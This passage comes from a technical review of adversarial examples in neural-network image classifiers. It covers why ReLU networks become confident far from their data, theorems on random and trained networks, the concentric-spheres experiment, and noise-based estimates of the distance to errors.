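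*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes the conclusion, arguing that capacity brings no real robustness because networks with wider layers were more vulnerable to a stronger, optimization-based attack by Carlini and Wagner. But Mądry and colleagues had tested their adversarially trained networks with a version of that attack, and the networks still classified 94.0% of MNIST digits and 46.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Whether extra capacity helps may depend on whether it is combined with adversarial training against a strong attack.

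Making models larger has limits as a remedy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from CIFAR-10 results to estimate that matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training images. It put human performance at about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

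More recent work extends the finding to language models, where the attacker changes text instead of pixels. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the number of adversarial training examples needed to cut an attack's success rate to 10% scales as model size to the power −0.42, so a model ten times larger needs about 38% as many examples, though each round of training takes more compute. No model reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack based on random tokens. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger image models are also more robust, whatever their training method, with attack success rates dropping by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, so it is weak evidence about perturbations computed from a model's gradient.

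### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that the behavior seen on the logistic curve also occurs in a large class of deep networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each.

As a number α grows, the scaled input αx moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return, and there are finitely many, so it eventually stays in one. From then on, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the highest score and any other grows linearly with α, and a softmax depends only on these gaps, so the confidence approaches 100%. This holds for almost every x, provided that no region gives two classes identical weights. The proof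 doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions and works for one as well as for 3,072.

In contrast, they proved that the confidence of an RBF network with K classes and a softmax output approaches 1/K as the input moves away from all the training points.

The ReLU theorem requires inputs that can be scaled without limit, but pixel values are bounded. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random images until a network was 99.9% confident, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled images to the valid range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% and 99.9% of them, respectively. Scaling by 8.1 and then clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the CIFAR-10 inputs were typically almost white.

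Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, extend the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the date of a brain scan. They report that a network can become nearly certain just a few years beyond its data. Smooth alternatives to ReLU don't necessarily avoid the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a network with GELU units and found that its output diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit levels off in one.

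Normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, makes more difference. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single normalization layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network bounded, however far the input is from the data. For transformers, the design behind most language models, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) shows that internal normalization alone does not bound the output, because some connections bypass it, but that normalization just before the final readout does. The 2018 theorem therefore doesn't apply to standard transformers. Their confidence may still level off at a high value, since a gap of only 10 between the scores of two classes gives 99.995% confidence.

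### From meaningless inputs to nearly real ones

The form of a model thus explains confident answers on meaningless inputs, but it doesn't by itself explain errors very close to real inputs. On the logistic curve with w = 2, going from 99% confidence in one answer to 99% in the other takes a change of 9.2 in the score, so x has to move by 4.6, about three quarters of the width of the data. In a logistic model with 3,072 inputs and weights that average 0.1 in size, changing each input by only 8/255 can move the score by 9.6, which is enough to make the same switch. Both models are confident almost everywhere, but the second can be confidently wrong next to a real input because many small changes add up.

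Training experiments also separate the two problems. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, and its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its average confidence on adversarial versions of test images stayed at 100%. A stronger method, which made the network unsure about everything within a set distance of each noise image, lowered that figure to 63.3%. Even then, using confidence to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones worked barely better than chance.

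## Networks with random weights

The 2014 argument explains the panda only if a deep network behaves almost like a linear classifier over the distance the attack covers. Untrained networks are a good place to check this because their weights are random, so any weakness must come from the network's design and from n, not from training data.

### How far away the boundary is

Take a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h ReLU units, and a single output whose sign is the answer:

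f(x) = [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₕ max(0, wₕ·x)] / √h.

In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) draw every entry of each weight vector wⱼ from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, so each vector has length about 1. They set each aⱼ to +1 or −1 at random. The input x has length √n, as it would if its coordinates were about 1 in size.

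Each product wⱼ·x then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves a mean square of 1/2. Adding h such terms with random signs gives a total with a typical size of about √(h/2), and dividing by √h gives an output with a typical size of about 0.71, whatever n and h are.

The gradient also has a length of about 0.71. Each unit that is on contributes aⱼwⱼ/√h to it, and the rest contribute nothing. About half the units are on and their signs are random, so the contributions add up to a length of about √(h/2)/√h, or 0.71.

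An output of 0.71 that falls by 0.71 per unit of distance reaches zero after a distance of about 1. For a 224 by 224 colour image, n = 150,528 and the input has length 388, so this distance is about 0.26% of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image it is 1.8%.

The step is small because the gradient is close to a random direction, so it is nearly perpendicular to the input. This network adds no constants to its scores, so its output is exactly ∇f·x, the scalar product of the gradient and the input. That makes the output far smaller than it would be if the two pointed the same way, and a short step along the gradient can cancel it. A step in a random direction would have to be about as long as the input to cancel the output.

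### Keeping the gradient steady

This calculation assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the step. But the gradient of a ReLU network changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so if enough units switched during the step, the output might not reach zero.

Few units switch over such a short distance. A random step of length 1 changes wⱼ·x by only about 1/√n, so a unit rarely switches unless wⱼ·x is already that close to zero. With n = 150,528, about one unit in 1,200 switches. For networks whose units apply a smooth function instead of a ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient changes by roughly 1/√n per unit of distance. The network is therefore almost linear over any distance much shorter than √n, however complicated it may be further out, and the attack needs a distance of only about 1.

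The attacker computes the step from the same weights, however, so it isn't random. Bubeck and colleagues therefore prove that the gradient changes little for every perturbation up to a given length. They cover these perturbations with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with n, but a large change in the gradient is so unlikely at each point that it is unlikely to occur anywhere on the grid. The proof needs an extra argument for ReLU units, because a unit can switch on or off between one grid point and the next. Fewer than 4n units can do so, which has little effect on the gradient if the hidden layer is much wider than n.

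### From shrinking layers to any width

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these theorems. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given input x and nearly all random weights, an attacker who follows the gradient in very small steps flips the answer within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the gradient stays long everywhere near the input, even if it isn't constant, so an attacker who keeps following it soon brings the network's output to zero.

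Daniely and Schacham stress that, unlike the concentration argument, the theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, even if some other classifier for the same task is robust. They consider tasks with a robust classifier more interesting, because people perform such tasks without being fooled.

Bubeck and colleagues extended the result to two-layer ReLU networks with a hidden layer wider than n, up to a width that grows almost exponentially with n, and proved that a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. In their simulations with one hidden layer, the step flipped all the random cases once n and h were both above 50. They allowed steps up to about 14 long, which is longer than the input when n is below 200, so this result is weaker than it sounds. The better evidence is that the average step length needed stayed roughly constant as n grew, in networks with up to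 six hidden layers.

They also note that the attacker doesn't need the gradient at each input. The direction a₁w₁ + … + aₕwₕ is the same for all inputs, and by the arithmetic above, a step along it only has to be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the one-step result for any fixed number of layers. The layer widths may differ greatly, as long as the narrowest layer is wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. The guaranteed perturbation is still proportional to ‖x‖/√n, but the constant factor grows exponentially with depth.

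Bartlett and colleagues also show that the result fails for extremely deep networks. Each random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. By their formula, two perpendicular inputs are about 71° apart after one wide layer and 60° apart after two. If the number of layers is at least n³ and the layers are wide enough, the output is almost the same for all inputs of the same length, so no perturbation that keeps the length can change the classification. Such a network is useless as a classifier, and for CIFAR-10 images it would need about 29 billion layers. But it has a large n and no adversarial examples, so a large n can't be sufficient by itself to make a random network vulnerable.

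Until 2022, the proofs required the width to be less than exponential in n, which left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this limit. They also allowed almost any activation function (the function that each unit applies to its input), as long as it is continuous and its slope doesn't grow too fast. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. There are still exceptions that depend on scale. If units respond only to inputs above 1 and x is much shorter than √n, nearly all units stay off and a small perturbation does nothing.

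Montanari and Wu point out that near-linearity explains why one simple gradient step finds an error, whereas concentration of measure can show only that an error lies near most inputs.

These theorems all concern fully connected networks, whereas most image classifiers of that period were convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth and any width have adversarial examples. The proof uses concentration of measure on the space of rotations, not on a distribution of images. It doesn't give a way to find the examples, and the distance it guarantees is larger than necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial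 Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√n and showed that a single gradient step is enough to reach such an example. Their proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and a width that doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next. They conjecture that a similar proof would work for the ReLU.

### What training can change

The theorems show that a random network's prediction changes, which counts as a wrong answer under the first of the three definitions. The network does not lose accuracy, because its original prediction was no better than a guess.

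Training can also align the gradient with the inputs, whereas the calculation for random weights depends on the two being nearly perpendicular. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, with n = 10,000, show how much this can matter. Measured from mid-grey, each image has a length of at most 50, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away. A linear classifier with random weights would have its boundary about 1/√n of that length away, or 0.5. The trained classifier, which gave the noise almost no weight, had its boundary about 0.5 × √5,000 = 35 away, making it about 70 times as robust even though both classifiers are linear and have the same n.

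In networks with random weights, a large n and near-linearity are enough to produce adversarial examples, because the gradient has no particular relation to the input. Near-linearity is a property of the network, not of the space, and even a nearly linear network can be robust if training gives it the right gradient. Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2019 training method that keeps networks nearly linear around each image and makes them withstand single-step attacks. If the network is close to linear there, an attacker gains little by taking more steps.

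Bartlett and colleagues left open whether ordinary training preserves the near-linearity that networks have at their starting weights. Daniely and Schacham had run a small test in 2020 on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the MNIST images to a length of 28, so the random-weight calculation predicts an adversarial example at a distance of about 1. For most images they found one a few units away. That is the right order of magnitude, but it doesn't show that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

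### Training that picks the fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, addressed the objection that trained networks aren't random. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on points that have length √n and are nearly perpendicular to one another. They proved that a robust network exists but that training leads to a fragile one.

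A simple example gives the idea. Let there be n training points, where point i has the value √n in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half the points have the label +1 and half −1. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit for each training point, and both give every point a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

- In the robust network, each unit has a negative constant that keeps it off unless the input is close to its own training point. For n = 10,000, the inputs have length 100, and no perturbation shorter than 50 can flip an answer.
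- In the fragile network, the weights are half as large and the constants are zero. At any training point, all the other units are exactly on the verge of switching on. An attacker who adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite label turns on 5,000 units very slightly. Their combined effect changes the score from 1 to −1, and the perturbation is only 2.83 long.

Training favours small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones. If gradient descent with very small steps fits all the training points under a standard loss, it keeps moving towards networks that satisfy the mathematical conditions for the smallest weights that give every point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that under their assumptions every such network is fragile, whatever its width. With k training points, a perturbation of size about √(n/k) changes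 the predicted class of every point, and only the sign of the perturbation differs between points.

The theorem covers only training points and requires k to be smaller than n. In experiments with random points and random labels, a single short perturbation still flipped nearly all the training points when there were many more than n of them. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

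Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions for data that fall into k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The trained network classifies new examples correctly, and the training set can be much larger than n. A robust network with one unit per cluster also exists. Flipping its answers takes a perturbation longer than √n/8, but one of length about √(n/k) is enough to flip the trained network's answers. If the clusters are tight, even the simple rule of copying the label of the nearest training point is both accurate and robust, so the data do not explain the trained network's vulnerability.

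The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it works on every two-layer network that this training could produce. That would explain why adversarial examples transfer, at least between networks of this kind. Frei and colleagues attribute the fragility to the same cause as that of a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster directions. Near any input, the trained network responds to all k cluster directions, so an attacker can push the input along all of them at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one.

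The inputs have length about √n, so a perturbation of √(n/k) is about 1/√k of the input's length, which doesn't depend on n. For a hundred clusters, the theorem gives the same relative perturbation whether n is ten thousand or a million. A larger n matters because it allows more clusters to be nearly perpendicular. There is room for about √n clusters if they are wide, and close to n if they are tight and their centres are exactly perpendicular.

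## Two concentric spheres and noisy photographs: how rare errors can lie near every input

Concentration of measure depends on data that spread evenly through the space, unlike the results on random weights and clustered data, which depend on how a network computes its answer. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task with evenly spread data to compare trained networks with a theorem.

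Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to say which sphere the point is on. The classes never overlap, and a program that compares the input's length with 1.15 classifies every point correctly in any dimension n.

### No errors in 20 million points

With n = 500, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It then made no errors on 20 million new points, half from each sphere.

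They attacked it with a search that followed the gradient in small steps and rescaled the point to its original length after each one. This kept the point on its sphere, so its correct label never changed and any new answer was wrong under all three definitions. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 was 1.25 apart. Starting from random points on that sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18, so the puzzle of 2013 also arises without photographs.

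The distance of 0.18 is more than half the gap between the spheres, which is 0.3. An ideal boundary, halfway between them, would be closer, at 0.15 from every inner point. But these errors lie on the inner sphere, among the data, rather than in the empty space where that boundary runs.

Random slices through the space did not reveal the problem. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle, but when the slice followed two directions that the attack had found, the network classified the entire outer circle as part of the inner sphere.

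The errors appeared only when the dimension n was large. With n = 2, a network trained on just 100 points made no errors on the two circles. For n from 10 to 90, the attack found no errors once training had progressed far enough, though a failed attack doesn't prove that there were none. At n = 100 the errors were about 0.7 away, and at n = 500 they were closer, at 0.18.

### How far away can the errors be?

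Suppose a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, so its errors cover a fraction 1 − p of the surface. Among regions of equal area, a round cap grows the least when extended by a given distance. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is therefore largest when the errors form a single cap, and this is the upper limit for every classifier with accuracy p.

To find that distance, let x₁ be the coordinate that points towards the centre of the cap. The squares of all n coordinates of a point add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. For large n, x₁ closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The cap consists of all the points where x₁ is greater than some height h. For it to cover a share 1 − p of the sphere, h must be Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve quantity stays below with probability p.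 Most points lie near the equator, where x₁ is close to zero, so they are about h from the cap. This gives

average distance to an error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the limit is 0.10 when n = 500 and 0.01 when n = 50,000. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface extends only 11° from the pole, but when n = 500 it extends to within 6° of the equator.

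Reducing the error rate increases the distance very slowly. With n = 500, the average distance is at most 0.23 even if the classifier makes only one error in ten million. To double the distance from 0.10, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

The factor of 1/√n comes from holding the radius at 1 while n grows, which makes the coordinates smaller. If the coordinates kept a typical size of 1, the radius would be √n and the limit for a 1% error rate would be 2.33 at any n, so the distance shrinks only relative to the radius.

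Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with 60 networks of three designs, trained on anywhere from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. This held for both an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and a much simpler one. They concluded that on this task the only way to gain much robustness is to make fewer errors. They also argued that adversarial examples are no different from other errors, since a typical error also lies close to a correctly classified point.

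The first ReLU network was too accurate for this comparison, and the theorem doesn't fully explain its errors. A cap 0.18 from the equator covers about three points in 100,000, so a network whose errors filled such a cap would have misclassified a few hundred of the 10 million inner test points, but the actual network misclassified none. Its errors must therefore be more scattered than a cap, and closer to most points than the theorem requires. The theorem's limit on distance also depends on the error rate, and the test gave only an upper bound on that rate. If the network got only one point in 10³⁰ wrong, the errors could be 0.5 away, and if it got none wrong, the theorem would set no limit on the distance.

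*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) later compared its guarantee on the two spheres with the cap's distance. The guarantee is smaller by a factor that depends on the error rates but not on n.

### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

The theorem takes the error rate as given. To see how a network can make so few errors without making none, Gilmer and colleagues studied a simpler design, in which each hidden unit squares its input and the network adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the decision boundary of this quadratic network is

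α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1,

where z₁, …, zₙ are the rotated coordinates and the α values depend on the weights. This is an ellipsoid whose axes extend 1/√αᵢ from the centre. It separates the spheres perfectly if it fits between them, which requires every axis to extend between 1 and 1.3, and so every α to lie between 0.59 and 1. A single α outside this range is enough to cause errors. If α₁ = 1.1, for example, the inner point with z₁ = 1 has a total of 1.1 and lands on the wrong side.

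With n = 500 and unlimited training data, the quadratic network got every α right, so it made no errors and had no adversarial examples. The ReLU network, in the same number of dimensions, had an adversarial example near every point tested. A large n therefore doesn't make errors unavoidable, even when the data are spread evenly.

When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to one million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 axes were wrong. They give the number of wrong axes as 325 in the text, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, and as 394 in a figure caption, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

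An extreme case shows how the wrong terms cancel. Suppose half the α values are 0.5 and the other half are 1.1, so that all 500 are wrong. For a point on the inner sphere, let q be the share of its squared length that lies in the coordinates with α = 1.1. The total is then

1.1q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.6q,

which exceeds 1 only if q is more than 5/6. But q is an average over hundreds of coordinates, so for a random point it is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.6, and the total stays close to 0.8. Fewer than one random inner point in 10³⁰ falls on the wrong side. An attacker can shift some of the point's length from one half of the coordinates to the other, and a move of about 0.36 is enough to cause an error.

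With n = 2, the same two values of α would put more than a quarter of the inner circle on the wrong side, and training would soon encounter and correct these errors. With n = 500, the larger n makes these errors so rare that no randomly sampled training or test set of realistic size would contain one.

A network can ignore much of its input and still make very few errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. The network could respond to at most half of the input directions, yet they estimated its error rates at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

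Training can also introduce new errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with every α in the correct range and trained it further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples. A network can lower its average loss by becoming more confident about typical points, and this one could do so even as some of its α values drifted out of range.

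*Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) discusses a related failure, which Nagarajan and Kolter had observed in 2019. They trained a network to tell two such spheres apart, then moved each training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere. The network misclassified every moved point, even though these points are spread as evenly as new random points, which such a network classifies well. The 2021 paper examines whether the data or the design of the network causes this failure.

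The classifier's design clearly matters on this task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points makes almost no errors on the two spheres, with or without an attack, even when trained on a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and one from each are about 1.64 apart. A point's distances to the training points therefore reveal which sphere it is on, and a perturbation can't change any of these distances by more than its own length. The distances vary less as n grows, so in this case concentration of measure makes a classifier more robust.

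### From spheres to noisy photographs

Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the cap theorem doesn't apply to them. But if an experimenter adds random noise to a photograph, the distribution of the noisy copies is known exactly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this distribution to link a network's errors on noisy copies to the distance to the nearest error.

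Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and a distance d away. Add independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, however many other coordinates there are. It exceeds d with probability 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the probability that a bell-curve quantity stays below a given number of standard deviations. Setting this equal to the error rate on noisy copies and solving for d gives

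d = σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, which affects only the length of the noise, about σ√n.

| Inputs (n) | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary | Noise ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 | 39 | 0.23 | 167 |

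If a network misclassifies one in a hundred noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image, and its boundary is roughly flat, the nearest error is 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. The calculation applies the √n advantage of chosen perturbations over random ones in reverse, using the error rate to find the distance.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a multi-step attack. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

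One example was a photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with that class, and an attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189. An attack free to aim at any class found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur). The poodle errors are therefore a poor guide to how far the panda is from the nearest error of any kind.

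Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that doesn't assume a flat boundary. If a classifier's error rate on noisy copies is below 50%, at least half of those copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) of an error. This is the bell-curve counterpart of the cap theorem, and a flat boundary is the most robust arrangement. All five networks they tested were close to this limit. But the theorem only limits distances from the noisy copies, so a classifier could in principle keep its errors far from the original photograph. Only the measurements show that these networks did not.

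As on the spheres, a low error rate isn't enough to keep errors far away. A flat boundary is 0.5 away only if the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 is about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues found that even ordinary accuracy on noisy images was hard to achieve. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images.

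### Noise as a test

Random noise can miss a nearby error almost every time. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that if a flat boundary is ε away, a random perturbation of length up to δ crosses it with probability at most

½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the perturbation is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary and n = 3,072, this probability is about one in ten million. For a fixed ratio of δ to ε, the number of random trials needed to find one error grows exponentially with n.

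The researchers also compared adversarial and random perturbations on trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. In a typical pair, the attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images that the network had classified correctly. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each successfully attacked image and counted the images for which at least one changed the network's answer. For two standard ImageNet networks, the attack succeeded on 94% and 97% of images.

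| Random perturbations, compared with the successful attack | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 0.17% | not measured |
| 5 times as long | 2.57% | not measured |
| 10 times as long | 40.57% | 2.5% and 1.4% |

The networks withstand random changes much better than chosen ones. When the random changes are ten times as long as the chosen ones, the ImageNet networks, which have 49 times as many inputs, withstand them better than the CIFAR-10 networks do. But random changes still alter the answer much more often than a flat boundary would allow. By the formula above, 2,000 random perturbations of that length should change the answer for at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. The actual figure was two in five. A likely reason is that the attack computed the gradient only once and searched along that single direction, so it may have missed closer errors. In that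 case, the random perturbations were more than ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one. The boundaries may also curve towards the image.

Sutton and colleagues explain the contrast with a simple model. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap almost completely, but nearly all of each ball's points lie close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so they are about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. In 10,000 dimensions the classifier is over 99.999% accurate, yet an attacker can change its answer by moving a typical point little more than 0.05. A random perturbation of length 2.5, fifty times as long, changes the answer only about 3% of the time, and in 100,000 dimensions almost never.

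This gap between random and chosen changes exists only when there is a margin between the typical point and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. As n grows, the typical point's distance from the boundary then shrinks as fast as the effect of random noise. A random perturbation of length 1 therefore changes the answer for about a quarter of the points however large n becomes, so the vulnerability is easy to detect.

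Ford and colleagues recommend noise as a test of defences, while Sutton and colleagues call random sampling inefficient. The positions are compatible because they concern noise of different lengths. Sutton and colleagues hold the total length fixed as n grows, so the noise moves the image less and less towards the boundary. Ford and colleagues hold the noise per pixel fixed, so the total length grows as √n and the share of noisy copies that cross a flat boundary stays the same. Trying a few thousand modest random changes is therefore a poor way to find adversarial examples, but estimating how far away they are from the error rate in heavy noise takes little computation and works if the boundary is nearly flat.

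This estimate would have exposed several failed defences. In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested published ImageNet defences, such as compressing the image or reducing its colour depth, that had seemed to work only because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. None of them improved accuracy in noise. But testing in noise can also miss a real improvement. The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues withstood small perturbations much better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, because its boundary was far from flat.

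### Noise as a defence

Training on noisy images is also a weak defence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with digits in 2014. With σ = 0.1, a noisy copy is typically only 0.1 closer to or further from a flat boundary than the original, so training on such copies does little to move a boundary that is already several tenths away.

Later experiments gave different results on how much training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved robustness to small perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly changed the share of CIFAR-10 images they could attack, and that heavy noise greatly reduced accuracy.

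Differences in method may account for much of this. Ford and colleagues varied the noise level from image to image, starting from zero, so their networks also saw nearly clean pictures. Sutton and colleagues drew all their noise at one scale, and in the strongest setting each pixel value could change by its full range. They also counted an image as vulnerable if a perturbation of any length up to 5 fooled the network, nearly three times the maximum length under the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The distance to a network's nearest errors could therefore grow from 0.5 to 1 without changing that count.

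Sutton and colleagues also criticise defences that classify many noisy copies of an input to detect or rule out an attack. They argue that these defences would need exponentially many copies to find one that changes the answer. That follows if the length of the noise is fixed, but not if the noise per pixel is fixed, so that the length grows with √n.

### Where the errors come from

All these results use a network's error rate to work out how close its errors lie, so they explain why a network that makes some errors has them nearby, but not why it makes any. The quadratic network partly explains this for the spheres, because when n is large, training can leave most of the axes wrong without ever sampling a point that the network misclassifies. For photographs, Ford and colleagues start from the fact that networks misclassify noisy pictures, and they note that people handle such pictures far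 better. Their formula traces adversarial examples to these errors but doesn't explain why networks make more of them than people do.

The model with two overlapping balls leaves the same gap. Its classes are so close together that a move of 0.1 turns a typical member of one into a typical member of the other, much as in the example with 10,000 weak inputs. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of an aeroplane takes a much larger move. Sutton and colleagues extend their theorems to other distributions and to curved boundaries, but the attack still succeeds only if the typical point is close to the boundary.

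It is also unclear why real data should resemble a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by looking for a set of images that contains 1% of the digits but is as far as possible from the rest. They took all images beyond a certain point along the direction in which the digits vary most. This set contained 1% of the test digits, and the average digit was 6.59 away from it.

| MNIST errors | Share of digits | Average distance to an error |
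|---|---|---|
| Constructed set | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The constructed set shows that a 1% error rate doesn't force errors to be close to most digits, although it is not the error set of any trained network. A sphere looks the same in every direction, but handwritten digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most. Errors placed far out along a direction of high variation can therefore stay far from nearly all digits. Later theorems apply to much more general distributions than the sphere, but their assumptions have to be checked separately for images.

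Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had twice the error rate of the ordinary one, yet its errors were nearly four times as far away. The 5.0 is an estimate, and Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller. Still, on the spheres, a higher error rate can only lower the limit on how far away errors can be, and the networks stayed close to that limit. On MNIST, the ordinary network's errors were much closer than its error rate required, so something other than their number made them close.

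## Theorems that say adversarial examples are unavoidable, checked against real images

The cap theorem sets an exact limit on robustness, but only for points spread evenly over a sphere. In 2018, three groups proved limits for much broader kinds of data. Two of the theorems apply to every classifier, and the third to every classifier that makes some errors. If photographs meet the theorems' assumptions, no training method can make a classifier fully robust.

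### Classes that fill the cube

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats each class as a probability distribution over the cube of possible images. The most important quantity in its theorem is U, the class's peak density. U is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube and 10 for a class spread evenly over a tenth of it.

Suppose a classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube's volume, which is true of every class except possibly one. The other labels then cover at least half of the cube, so by concentration of measure nearly every point lies within a short distance ε of them. The points further away than that make up at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. An image of the class is safe only if it is one of these points, and the class can have at most U times that much probability there. So the classifier either gets a random image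 of the class wrong already, or gives a wrong answer somewhere within ε of it, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the proof in its appendix gives π, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the corrected form. They also replace ε with the mean squared change per coordinate, γ. Since ε² = nγ, the bound becomes

1 − U·exp(−πnγ)/(2π√(nγ)).

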